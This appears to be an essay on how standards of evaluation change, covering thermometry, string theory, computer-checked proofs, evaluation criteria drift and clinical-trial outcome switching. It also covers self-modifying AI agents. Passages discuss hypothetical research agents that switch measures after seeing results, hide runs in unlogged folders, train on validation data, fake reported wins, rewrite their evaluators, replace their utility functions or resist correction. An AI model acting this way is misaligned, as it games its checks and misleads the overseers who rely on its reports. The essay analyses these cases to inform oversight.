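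A circular procedure can still get closer to the right answer, as a problem of Daniel Fahrenheit's shows. He wanted the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel he mixed them in warmed or cooled the result. To avoid this, the vessel had to start at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests guessing a starting temperature for the vessel, then using each result as the starting temperature for the next attempt. Say the fluids alone would settle at 40°, and the vessel makes up a fifth of the total capacity for heat. If the vessel starts at 50°, the mixture comes out at 42°. Starting the vessel at 42° with fresh fluids gives 40.4°, and the next attempt gives 40.08°, so each error is a fifth of the one before.

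Circular revision of standards does not always converge. Chang calls alchemy a glorious dead end, from which people learned a lot but then had to start again elsewhere.

### What kept the thermometer honest

Broken thermometers that always read 20° would pass Regnault's test, because they would agree with one another perfectly. They would still fail as thermometers, because their readings don't rise when water is heated to a boil. Scientists stopped trusting sensation for fine distinctions, or when a hand had just been in hot water. But throughout all these revisions, they still expected a thermometer to agree with the senses in plain cases, such as boiling water and ice.

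The new standard also explained why the old one failed. In the three-bucket test, the hands give different results from the thermoscope because each hand has adapted to a different temperature. The agent in the earlier example that ended up testing models on two-page extracts had no such explanation. The only faults it found with the users' original questions were that they were slow and awkward to mark.

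Regnault's test was independent of the competing theories of heat. It required that one thing not have two temperatures at once, and someone who thought heat was a fluid could insist on that as firmly as someone who thought it was motion.

Philosophers disagree about what sort of improvement this was. Chang holds that nobody can compare a thermometer with the true temperature, so progress can only mean gains in virtues such as precision and consistency. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, thinks this is too modest. He argues that when methods resting on different assumptions converge on the same increasingly precise number, that number reflects something in the world that doesn't depend on anyone's interests. His example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the jiggling of grains in a liquid,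 Robert Millikan from the charge on the electron, and others from the blue of the sky. Perrin relied on the jiggling, whereas it interfered with Millikan's measurements, so the two are unlikely to have made the same mistake.

Isaac has the stronger argument where the methods are independent. Thermometry is a weaker example. In the nineteenth century Claude Pouillet found that an air thermometer, an electrical thermometer and several alcohol thermometers all put the freezing point of mercury near −40°C. The agreement is impressive, but the instruments weren't wholly independent, because he had used the same cooling mixture to connect them.

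### Winners and the standards they write

In each of these episodes, the people judging the change already use the new standard. Laudan accepted this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he said we can measure past progress by our own standards, whatever the scientists of the time were aiming for. Historians call this approach whiggish, after the British historians who described the past as steady progress towards their own time.

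But almost any standard passes such a test if it survives. If creationists had won in geology, geologists would now measure the subject's progress by its agreement with scripture, and they would conclude that it had made great progress. Laudan's answer also leaves a gap in his account of rationality, because if the verdict doesn't depend on the reasons scientists had at the time, it can't explain why they chose as they did.

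Imre Lakatos rewrote historical episodes as they should have happened, then used them to support his theory of method. Historians objected that these accounts weren't history and so couldn't fairly test the theory. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, historians generally distrust philosophers who judge the past. Paul Feyerabend argued that Galileo introduced a new kind of reasoning partly through rhetorical trickery, that it happened to win, and that there is no point in calling it rational or irrational in any absolute sense.

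Selection also distorts the historical record. Suppose scientists propose a hundred changes of standard, half of them good, and fields adopt forty of the good ones and fifteen of the bad. All fifty-five will look like improvements to people trained in them. The forty-five rejected changes, ten of them good, will mostly drop out of the textbooks, so a philosopher looking for cases will find what looks like an unbroken run of success. Laudan's examples are of this kind. They can show that a field is able to change its standards for good reasons, but not how often that happens.

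A change of standards is easier to judge if we ask what the losing side could have accepted at the time. A Cartesian who predicted that the Earth was elongated at the poles could have conceded when the surveyors returned from Lapland with measurements showing that it was flattened. That test didn't rely on anything Newton's followers had introduced. But a Cartesian who cared most about why the planets all orbit in the same direction could fairly complain that Newton's theory didn't explain it, and no measurement of the Earth would answer that complaint.

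### String theory and support without experiments

Physicists are still arguing about whether to trust a theory before experiments have confirmed it, so nobody can yet judge this proposed change in standards by its outcome. The dispute concerns string theory, according to which the basic constituents of matter are tiny vibrating strings. Its supporters hope it will unite gravity with quantum physics, but detecting the strings directly would probably require energies far beyond those of any accelerator. Many physicists still trust the theory after decades without a decisive experiment. The philosopher Richard Dawid, who trained as a physicist, argued in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013) that they may have good grounds.

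He gives three reasons. Physicists have looked hard for another theory that would do the same job and haven't found one. Earlier theories from the same tradition with the same advantages, notably the standard model of particle physics, later passed their tests. And string theory has turned out to explain things nobody designed it to explain.

The cosmologists George Ellis and Joe Silk replied in *Nature* in 2014 with *Defend the integrity of physics*. They thought supporters of untestable theories were trying to weaken the testing requirement because their theories couldn't meet it. They also listed ideas that had been elegant, compelling and wrong, such as Lord Kelvin's theory that atoms are knots in the ether and Fred Hoyle's universe without a beginning.

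Dawid's first argument has some force, and in 2015 he, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger set it out as a theorem in probability. Suppose there is a 50% chance that string theory has serious undiscovered rivals, and that if it does, physicists would by now have had a 40% chance of finding one. They haven't found one, which raises the probability that there are none from 50% to 62.5%. But if the search was so narrow that it had only a 5% chance of finding a rival, the probability rises to just over 51%. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how good the search was, and the people best placed to judge that are mostly string theorists.

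Laudan had made a related point against Achinstein, that scientists can hardly ever justifiably claim to have thought of every possible theory. He describes the history of science as a record of such claims being refuted. Dawid's argument doesn't require scientists to have thought of every theory, only that their failure to find alternatives be some evidence for the theory they have. Still, the history is a reason to keep the resulting increase in confidence small.

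Dawid also disagrees with Ellis and Silk about what would stay fixed. He wants to change how much confidence a theory can earn before it is tested, but he agrees that experiments would settle the matter if anyone could do them. Ellis and Silk suspect that once physicists are allowed to be confident without a test, they will no longer feel the need for one.

The proposal plainly grew out of string theory's difficulties, which is a bad sign for its independence, but it is general enough to check against other theories. Most particle physicists believed in the Higgs boson long before it was detected in 2012, for reasons much like Dawid's, and they were right. Ellis and Silk give examples that point the other way. A few hand-picked cases won't settle whether such reasons are reliable. Someone would have to list theories that had this kind of support before they were tested, without looking at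 the results, and then count how many passed.

Until someone does that, Laudan's older distinction between accepting a theory and pursuing it applies here. Dawid's arguments are decent reasons for some physicists to keep working on string theory, but much weaker reasons to believe it.

### Proofs that a computer checks

For most of the history of mathematics, a proof was an argument that another mathematician could read and be convinced by. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand arrangements of countries, which nobody could check by hand, and had a computer check them, which took more than a thousand hours. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepted the theorem was changing the meaning of "proof", because the argument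 now relied on an experiment with a machine.

The old standard, checking by human mathematicians, had a mixed record on the four-colour theorem. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found an error. Some proofs are also too large for people to check fully. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the best way to stack spheres that relied on extensive computer calculation. After several years, a team of referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check it any further.

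Hales responded by adopting a stricter standard, formal proof. People or programs write out every step of a formal proof in a language a computer can read, and a small program called the kernel checks each step against the rules of logic. Georges Gonthier had completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in 2005, and Hales's team finished one of the Kepler conjecture in 2014. Both proofs confirmed the original results.

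On three of the four questions, this is the clearest of the six cases. Mathematicians changed how they check proofs but kept the same rules of logic. They made the change because human readers miss errors in long arguments, a reason that doesn't depend on which theorem is being proved. A kernel is short enough for people to inspect, and a sceptic can write another one and run the same proof through it. Anyone can compare the two standards on the same arguments and see which misses more mistakes.

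The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician had in mind, so a person still has to read the definitions. Goldbach's conjecture, which is unproved, says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone carelessly defined a prime as "2 or any odd number above 1", the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines, since 4 is 2 plus 2 and every larger even number is 3 plus an odd number above 1. The theorem would be worthless even though each step was valid.

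AI systems now produce proofs faster than people can read them. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one model. The Xena Project, in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), reports that about 45% of them came with code that a proof checker can run. Outside mathematicians could check the rest only in the traditional way, by reading them. According to Retraction Watch, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the day after posting them because of a sign error.

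It is harder to tell whether mathematicians' aim is changing along with the way they check proofs. The mathematician William Thurston wrote in 1994 that the unease about Appel and Haken's proof had little to do with whether it was correct. People wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and a thousand hours of calculation didn't explain that. A formal proof may not explain it either. If mathematicians came to judge success only by whether a proof had been formally verified, they would have given up understanding as an aim without anyone having argued against it.

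Mathematicians have not yet changed their standards for proofs produced by AI. In November 2026, an AI system proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem about the limits of quantum computers. The proof came with a certificate from the Lean proof checker, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported that human experts had also gone through the argument and understood it. That was one proof of a famous conjecture, but with hundreds of manuscripts arriving in a day, mathematicians will have to decide which ones are worth understanding.

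## How people change a measure once results are coming in

In the historical cases, fields took years or decades to change their standards, but someone grading an AI model's answers can do it in minutes. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine professionals use EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. A model had extracted the names of people, companies and other things from 100 tweets, and the participants had to decide what made its answers good. EvalGen suggested criteria, which participants could edit, and wrote several versions of a check for each one. Meanwhile, the participants marked answers good or bad, and the tool kept the versions that best matched their marks.

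The participants worked out their criteria by marking answers, even though they needed criteria to mark them. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift, a term that covers both good and bad revisions. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw a new kind of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them first required every extracted item to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they wanted to require only that most items were. Another participant hadn't decided how to treat hashtags until the model kept the symbol in some answers and dropped it in others. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. Even people who marked some answers before choosing any criteria kept refining their criteria afterwards.

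Adding a criterion for a new kind of failure is usually harmless, because the failure would be bad whichever model produced it. Relaxing "all" to "most" is more doubtful. The model's answers prompted that change, but whether a stray common noun matters depends on what the list of names is for. A few do little harm in a search index, but if a program sends a legal notice to every company on the list, the original rule was right and the participants were relaxing the standard to suit the model.

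Refusing to revise a measure also has a drawback. One participant twice marked an answer as bad, without believing it was, only to be consistent with earlier marks.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle if people had more time, since new answers keep raising new questions, much as new cases do in a court. Their study can't establish that because it was small and only three participants went back to the tool for another round. It does show that experienced people given a simple task could not write down everything they wanted before they saw the results.

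### Experts, lay users and models

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) compared the criteria people write before and after seeing answers. They recruited five dietitians, five mathematics teachers and ten people who had used services like theirs, and gave the same task to five language models. Everyone first read a request, such as one for advice on breakfast cereal, and wrote criteria for a good answer. Then they read three AI-written answers and revised or added to their criteria.

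All three groups changed their criteria. Before seeing the answers, the dietitians relied on their training. One, for example, wanted cereals with less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar. After they saw the answers, their average number of criteria about layout rose from 0 to 1.4, while the average about asking the client follow-up questions fell from 2.6 to 0.6. The answers seem to have drawn their attention to what was on the page.

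People were better than the models at noticing what was wrong or missing. When one answer on weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that excluded both, while the models' criteria allowed them. On diet safety, the dietitians averaged 1.2 criteria before reading the answers and 2.0 new or revised ones afterwards, while the models averaged 1.2 before and 0.2 afterwards. The models mostly turned features of the answers into requirements, so a flawed answer could shape the criteria and then meet them. These were models from 2024 working from minimal instructions, and current ones may do better.

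After reading the answers, all the groups also tended to converge on the same features. One answer began by stating whether the cereal was a good choice, and a dietitian then made that a requirement. Szymanski and colleagues ask whether such changes are real drift or closer to overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely to work on new ones. Their study can't distinguish the two, because everyone with the same request saw the same answers. Showing half the dietitians a different set would help. If the two halves' criteria then differed in line with the answers they saw, the criteria would reflect those answers more than the dietitians' considered view of good advice.

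They recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any output, then return for a slow review to find errors and omissions. That seems sensible, but they didn't test whether it leads to better evaluations.

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

Unlike the people in these two studies, those who run clinical trials often have much to gain from a particular verdict. They name a primary outcome, the measure that mainly decides whether a treatment worked, and usually several secondary ones. Outcome switching means reporting different outcomes from the planned ones. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* defines it to include dropping or adding a primary outcome, swapping one with a secondary outcome, or changing when it is measured.

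Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the trial's protocol or its entry in a public register, and found that 58 had discrepancies that needed correcting. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the planned secondary ones. They also added 365 outcomes without declaring them as new, an average of more than five per trial.

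All five journals had endorsed CONSORT, a set of reporting guidelines that lets researchers change an outcome if they declare the change and give a reason. Goldacre and colleagues therefore counted declared changes as correct. Researchers declared only about 14% of the outcomes they added. Goldacre's team followed the rule in its own study, adding two outcomes at the end and explaining why.

Later audits suggest that the problem is widespread and easy to miss. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* found that 55% of 292 trials at German university medical centres changed a primary outcome after the trial began, and 23% made a major change. For 41 of the trials, the latest registry entry matched the trial's paper, so the change was visible only in older versions of the entry.

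The changes can also look minor. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* reports major discrepancies in 76 of 285 trials from journals of digestive and liver medicine. The most common, in 32 trials, was a change in when the outcome was assessed. Only four trials introduced a new primary outcome. But measuring pain at six weeks instead of twelve can change the result as much as measuring a different outcome.

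Researchers vary in how often they disclose that they changed a primary outcome. *Assessment of transparency and selective reporting of interventional trials studying colorectal cancer* found that 23 of 101 trials had switched primary outcomes, and none of the 23 articles mentioned it. Researchers studying COVID-19 early in the pandemic did somewhat better. *Completeness and consistency of primary outcome reporting in COVID-19 publications* found that they changed the primary outcome in 19 of 87 registry entries and justified eight of those changes in print.

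It is less clear how often people switch because of the results. Of the 16 switches whose effect could be judged in the colorectal audit, six favoured statistically significant findings. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review in which switching favoured significant findings in half the trials, a figure the reviewers thought was probably too low. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* also describes a study of stroke trials in which negative findings tended to go with omitted outcomes and positive findings with added ones. Carelessness doesn't easily explain that pattern, though it may explain many individual cases.

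### What choosing afterwards does to the error rate

Suppose a drug for back pain does nothing. A trial measures pain, sleep, mobility, days off work and the doctor's overall rating, and on each measure there is a 5% chance that luck alone will make the drug look effective. If the researchers choose one measure in advance, their chance of a false positive is 5%.

If researchers wait and report whichever of five measures looks best, they avoid a false positive only when all five come out negative. For independent measures, the chance of that is 0.95^5, or about 77%, so the false-positive rate is about 23%. If they can also choose between two measurement dates, they have ten chances, and the rate rises to 40%. Real measures overlap, since people in less pain tend to sleep better, so the increase would be smaller, but the rate would still be above 5%.

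The increase comes from choosing the measure after seeing the results. If the researchers tossed a coin to decide whether to swap pain for sleep, before seeing any data, the rate would stay at 5%.

When researchers can choose a measure after seeing the results, many of the successes that doctors read about can be false. Say companies test 100 drugs, of which 20 work. With one measure fixed in advance, the trials might detect 16 of the good drugs and wrongly pass four of the 80 useless ones, so a fifth of the successes would be false. With a free choice among five measures, about 18 useless drugs would pass. Even if the trials detected all 20 good drugs, nearly half of the successes would be false.

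Researchers who disclose that they used five measures can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence on each. If each measure has to meet a 1% threshold, the overall false-positive rate falls back to about 5%. A reader who sees only the measure that passed can't make that correction.

The problem is bigger for the hypothetical agent in the training-run example, which can choose among forty runs as well as several measures. Suppose none of its recipes is actually better than the standard one. If each comparison has a 5% chance of a false win and the comparisons are independent, there is an 87% chance that at least one recipe will look better, even on a single fixed measure. If the agent can also change the measure, a false winner is almost certain.

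### Rules that leave room for a change

Researchers preregister a study by putting its plan in a permanent, public, time-stamped record before they begin. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) identifies undisclosed departures from the plan as the problem. Researchers can also depart from the plan openly. This doesn't lower the false-positive rate, since someone can pick whichever of five measures gives the best result and say so. But readers who know about the change can treat the result with more caution, and they can look up the original measure in the public record.

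In a registered report, a journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect their data. It then agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, provided they carry out the plan properly, so they have little to gain from switching to a more flattering measure. In 2021 Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared registered reports in psychology with ordinary papers. Researchers reported support for their first hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Part of the gap may arise because people choose registered reports for riskier ideas.

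Trial researchers can sometimes safely change even the primary outcome before they learn who received which treatment (unblinding). E9, an international guideline on trial statistics, treats a new primary outcome after unblinding as almost always unacceptable.

The American trial of remdesivir for COVID-19 in 2020 shows how researchers can legitimately change a measure during a study. The original primary outcome was each patient's condition on an eight-point scale on day 15. Evidence from outside the trial then suggested that the illness often lasted longer than people had thought, so a single check on day 15 might miss a benefit. When 72 patients had enrolled, statisticians who did not know the treatment assignments or the outcomes proposed measuring time to recovery instead. The team kept the old outcome as a secondary one and reported both, so anyone who distrusted the new measure could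 check the old one. Patients on the drug recovered in a median of 10 days, against 15 on placebo, and they also did better on the original scale.

Adaptive designs let researchers change a trial in response to its results, provided they have written down the possible changes before it starts. They might plan to stop early if a drug is clearly working, recruit more patients, or drop one of two doses. The current draft guidance from the FDA, the American drug regulator, is *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), which an international council of regulators and drug companies drew up. Under this guidance, researchers have to justify using an adaptive design and specify when they will look at the data, what rule they expect to follow and how they will analyse the outcome.

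The draft guidance doesn't list replacing the primary outcome among the common adaptations. Researchers who plan to choose during the trial between different treatment effects to estimate, perhaps in different groups of patients, must fully define every candidate beforehand. The analysis can then adjust for the number of candidates. According to the draft, enlarging a trial in response to the estimated effect can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis doesn't adjust for it. Picking the treatment that looks best also tends to exaggerate its benefit.

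The guidance also limits who can see the results. A committee independent of the company sees them by treatment group, but the company, the investigators and the patients do not. Even so, if the planned sample size depends on the estimated effect, anyone who knows the rule and the committee's decision on the new size can work out how well the drug is doing. The FDA draft suggests allowing only a few possible sizes, so that each one could result from a wide range of effects.

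A rule written in advance still leaves room for judgement. Suppose the plan is to keep the more effective of two doses, but both work equally well and the higher one has an unexpected safety problem. The committee can depart from the rule if the plan describes what kinds of reason would justify this and uses statistics that remain valid when the rule isn't followed. Some of this is good practice for any trial. RAPS's *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20* reports an industry comment that many of the considerations in the draft E20 guideline apply equally to trials with fixed designs.

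### Which rules an automated researcher could evade

The trial rules require researchers to decide on a change before the results can influence it, or to choose it from a list they wrote beforehand. The people deciding should be blind to the results where possible. Researchers should also explain the change, record it and keep reporting the measure they originally planned.

The system an automated researcher runs on can log every run and time-stamp every version of the plan, which few human laboratories manage. But an agent that can finish a study in an hour could also try ten measures in an unlogged folder, then register the best one as if it had planned to use it from the start. People can do the same more slowly. In the colorectal audit, researchers had registered 49 of the 101 trials retrospectively. A log is useful only if it covers all the agent's computing and the agent can't edit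 it. Someone also has to read the older versions of the plan, as the German audit showed.

Blinding is easier with a machine in one way, because a fresh copy of the agent hasn't seen the results. But asking the copy to choose a measure may reveal something about them, as a new sample size does in a trial. If the team starts a fresh copy only when the loss has been disappointing, the copy can infer that it was. The team could avoid this by asking on a fixed schedule, such as after every tenth run. The copy may also know from published papers which measures tend to favour which recipes, which a schedule can't prevent.

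A stated reason is the easiest requirement to meet insincerely. A language model can write a plausible case for any of five measures. The trial rules offer limited protection, because CONSORT requires a reason and Goldacre and colleagues did not judge whether the reasons were good. A team could ask for a reason that makes a testable prediction. If the agent thinks loss is a poor measure of usefulness, it should predict which of two new models users will prefer before anyone asks them. Or the team could set the condition for a change in advance, as adaptive designs do, and switch to accuracy if users disagree with the loss ranking on more than 10 of 30 pairs of models.

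Reporting the old measure is harder to fake, provided someone other than the agent calculates it. In the training run this would take almost no extra work, because the system computes the loss anyway. It would take more work for the team testing models on long reports, where human marking took a week. Goldacre's team spent between one and seven hours checking each trial, but a program could compare an agent's registered list with its results table in seconds to confirm that every planned measure was reported. The program would also have to check that nobody had changed how the old measure was calculated.

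Someone has to enforce these rules. The five journals had publicly endorsed CONSORT, yet they published only 23 of the 58 correction letters, and the *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* published none. The *New England Journal* replied that it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report. An agent's operators could be stricter by having their system reject any report that leaves out a planned measure.

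Clinical trials are an easier case than open-ended research because doctors usually know what recovery looks like before a trial begins. The participants in the tweet study didn't know what they wanted until they had seen some answers. They could still have fixed their criteria before applying them, by using 40 tweets to work out the criteria, writing them down, and then marking the answers to the other 60 without revising the criteria. The results on those 60 could not have influenced the criteria, so the false-positive rate would be the same as with a measure chosen in advance.

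If the 60 tweets revealed another kind of bad answer, the participants could revise the criteria again, but they would need new tweets to test the revision. An agent that kept changing its measure would also need new data each time. It can produce new runs easily, but if the final check is whether people find a model useful, every round takes more of their time.

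## Formal models of an old standard judging a new one

Besides testing a new measure on fresh data, a researcher can use the old measure to decide whether to adopt it. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) applies this test to a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement by the old measure.

The machine starts with a problem solver, which acts on the world, and a proof searcher, which looks for useful rewrites. The searcher reasons from axioms about the hardware, the machine's own code and its environment. A further axiom states its utility function, a formula that scores how well things can be expected to go. In Schmidhuber's main example, the score is the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its life. The searcher tries candidate rewrites until it can prove a statement of this form:

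expected utility after making this rewrite now > expected utility of keeping the present code

The machine then makes the rewrite. If it kept its present code, it would continue searching, so the comparison also covers every rewrite it might find later. Schmidhuber uses this to prove that each rewrite is the best available, provided the axioms are consistent and the machine judges rewrites by its present utility function.

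The machine may even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better according to the old one. For example, a simpler formula that led to the same choices in less time might qualify. The chain of justification ends at the axioms and the first utility function.

### What the proof protects

The agent that ended up testing models on two-page extracts compared each new measure only with the one before. A Gödel machine rewrites itself only if it can prove that the rewrite is an improvement, counting everything that follows from it, including later rewrites. Suppose the machine's utility function was the number of the users' original questions that the team's final model would answer correctly. The agent's five changes lowered that number. If the first change would lead to the other four, the machine could not prove that the first was an improvement, however sensible it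 looked alone.

The same rule can keep a bad measure in place. Suppose the utility function rewards low validation loss, but users would be better off with a model that has a higher loss. The machine could switch to accuracy only if it proved that pursuing accuracy would lower the loss. Evidence about users could justify dropping loss only if the function rewarded usefulness itself.

In an extreme case Schmidhuber describes, the machine is in an environment where it earns the most reward by repeating one action forever, as fast as possible. It may then delete most of its slower software, including the proof searcher. This is an improvement by its utility function, but it leaves the machine unable to find further improvements.

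Requiring proof also makes the machine very conservative. Kurt Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must pass up some real improvements. It must also pass up those it lacks the time or memory to prove. Schmidhuber replies that if no proof exists, people can't do much either. That seems wrong for research, where people often have good evidence for a change but no proof, as the remdesivir team did.

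Schmidhuber allows proofs about probabilities, so the machine needn't be certain that a rewrite will work. But the machine would need axioms connecting training recipes to accuracy to prove that a recipe will probably raise accuracy, and nobody has a reliable set. His earlier practical systems used a weaker rule and periodically undid any self-modification that had not led to a lasting rise in the rate of reward. More recent descendants, such as the Red Queen Gödel Machine, also rely on experiments instead of proofs.

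### Agents that can replace their own utility functions

A Gödel machine judges a new utility function by the old one because its designer required it to. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines which agents would do so without that requirement. In the paper's model, an agent chooses an action at each step and can also choose the utility function it will use from then on.

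One example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each turn. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on how it calculates the value of doing so.

As an invented example, suppose the agent expects a reward of 0.6 per turn while it tries to win and 0.1 per turn once it stops trying. Each turn counts for 90% as much as the one before, so a constant reward adds up to ten times the reward for one turn.

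| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the chess goal | Switch to "always 1" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present function, assuming it will play as well as before | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present function, expecting its play to change | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent switches goals. The ignorant agent sees no difference, so it may ruin its play by accident. The realistic agent keeps the chess goal because it expects to play badly without it. Its 1.5 includes one last good move, made along with the switch. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any changes it makes to itself will be harmless as judged by its original utility function. An earlier result showed only that at least one optimal policy avoids self-modification.

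Research agents can make the same mistakes. An agent that adopts accuracy as its measure because run 31 will then count as a success reasons like the hedonistic agent. The agent with the two-page extracts was closer to the ignorant agent, because it didn't consider how the new measure would change its later choices.

The proof assumes that the agent knows what every self-modification will do and plans perfectly. It also covers only changes to the agent itself. A realistic chess agent might still tamper with the chess program to report wins that never happened. Similarly, a research agent could keep the goal of low loss but meet it by training on the validation text.

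Everitt and colleagues measure success by the original utility function, which they assume captures what the designers want. They admit that this makes the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological". If the designers chose the wrong function and try to correct it, the agent will resist. Even if the designers meant the function to change as the agent learned what people value, a realistic agent would have a reason to stop learning.

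One way around this is to put the learning inside a function that never changes. Utility in this formal model can depend on everything the agent has observed, so a function could score models by what users' ratings so far suggest. New ratings would change the scores without changing the function. The designers would still have to stop the agent from influencing the ratings and know at the start that users' ratings were what mattered.

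### Concepts the old standard can't credit

Cao and Yang divide the verifier gap into two problems. In the milder one, researchers have a clear test but must wait for the result, as when a drug needs years of trials. In the deeper one, a new concept is valuable for tasks that nobody can yet state in the old terms, so no existing test can measure its value. The value of entropy, for instance, became clear through the theories and technologies that people developed with it.

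Cao and Yang propose two conditions for a useful new concept. First, it must shorten the solutions to a family of tasks by more than the length of its own definition. Second, it must let the system solve some tasks that it could not solve before with the same search effort.

For example, a shop charges £7 an item and its billing program can only add. The bill for 5 items is 7+7+7+7+7, which takes nine symbols, and bills for 5, 8, 10 and 12 items take 66 symbols in total. Multiplication shortens these four bills to 7×5, 7×8, 7×10 and 7×12, which take 14 symbols. If defining multiplication takes 20 symbols, the new total is 34, so multiplication meets the first condition. It would not meet it for the first bill alone, which would grow from 9 symbols to 23 with the definition included. Multiplication also meets the second condition if the program searches only for solutions of up to 30 symbols.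 The program then can't produce a bill for 40 items by addition, which takes 79 symbols, but it can by multiplication, which takes four.

The formulas need a small repair because Cao and Yang treat an unreachable solution as infinitely long. If the bill for 40 items is in the family, the old total is infinite, and any concept that makes every bill solvable meets the first condition, however long its definition. If a concept leaves even one bill unsolvable, both totals are infinite and it fails the condition. The first condition makes sense if it covers only tasks that were already solvable, as in the example.

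A larger difficulty is that someone has to supply the list of tasks. Multiplication also gives the area of a field, but a program with only small bills on its list would not count that use. If the list held only the first bill, the program would reject multiplication altogether. A team that tests models only on answerable questions likewise has no task that shows the value of recognising an unanswerable one. The conditions can explain why a concept was worth having once its uses are known, but they can't be used to find them.

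Until real outcomes arrive, Cao and Yang would use substitute measures that are easy to compute, such as whether a concept shortens the description of existing data or improves predictions on held-out observations. They would also keep some apparently useless concepts for a while in case they prove useful. They warn that a system can learn to satisfy the substitutes without producing anything valuable, as the early discovery program EURISKO did, so it has to keep correcting them against real results. Their proposal is a conceptual framework that they have not tested in a working system.

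### Paying for a new law in bits

Wang and Buehler (2026), in *Self-Revising Discovery Systems for Science*, used description length in a working system that looked for a law to predict how much each part of a protein moves. The data were B-factors, which describe how blurred an atom's position looks in a crystal. One component, the Breaker, picked proteins likely to expose faults in the current law, and another, the Builder, proposed revisions.

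A revision had to reduce this total:

length of the law + length of the data given the law

One way to send measurements to a colleague is to send a law, then the corrections needed to recover the data from its predictions. A complicated law takes more bits to send, but it may need fewer bits of corrections. The system refitted the old and new laws to all the evidence collected so far, and adopted the new one only if that law and its corrections took fewer bits in total.

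It accepted 25 of 388 proposals over four rounds. Between the first two rounds, the law grew by 39.1 bits but needed 48.1 fewer bits of corrections, a net gain of 9.0 bits. The next two revisions gained 37.3 and 54.3 bits while also shortening the law. The final law multiplies two quantities: how loosely a part's neighbours hold it, and how much it participates in the protein's slowest collective motion. Both quantities were available from the start, but Wang and Buehler count the product as a new kind of quantity, and therefore as a change of framework.

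The share of variation that the law explained rose from 48% to 68%, then fell to 54% and 41%, so someone watching only the fit might have stopped the project. Wang and Buehler explain that the Breaker kept adding harder proteins and that the evidence grew from 122 observations to 1,171. This is plausible, and the comparison between laws doesn't depend on it, because both laws in each pair were tested on the same evidence. The final law still leaves more than half the variation unexplained.

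The first gain, of 9 bits, could be luck. If the old law were correct, a single proposal fixed in advance would have at most about a 1 in 500 chance of saving that much, but among hundreds of proposals, one might well do so. The last gain, of 54 bits, would be extremely unlikely to occur by luck. These estimates are rough because they treat the observations as independent, and neighbouring parts of a protein tend to move together.

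In the test, the system could revise its vocabulary but not its proxy for motion, the B-factor. Wang and Buehler note that B-factors also reflect disorder and the way molecules pack in the crystal. A law that predicted packing better would pass the test even if it predicted motion no better.

They also define a verified change of framework in general terms. The old kinds of object and operation must carry over, any splitting or renaming must be recorded, and the old results must stay open to inspection. The new framework's test must accept both the old results and the new ones. This resembles Laudan's requirement that a new aim preserve much of the best past work, but a new test that accepted everything would meet all these conditions. This loophole didn't affect the protein system, which kept the same test throughout, but an agent that could rewrite its evaluator might exploit it.

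In *Sheaf-Theoretic Transport and Obstruction for Detecting Scientific Theory Shift in AI Agents*, Olivieri and Hernández (2026) suggest a stricter comparison, which includes checking whether a new theory agrees with the old one where both should apply. In everyday physics, speeds add. In relativity, two speeds of 1% of the speed of light combine to 1.9998%, almost the same answer, but two speeds of 60% combine to about 88% instead of 120%. A replacement that got the slow case wrong would count as a failure. This check therefore applies the old standard only where it has a good record. In their tests on small physics-inspired cases, the method usually picked the intended theory, but it chose from a list they had supplied.

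### A judge outside the search

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Discovery Claims*, object that a description-length test scores a revised system on the same evidence used to fit it. They propose a two-part audit to check whether the old evaluator could have recognised the claimed success at all, and whether the success holds up under a judge that played no part in the search.

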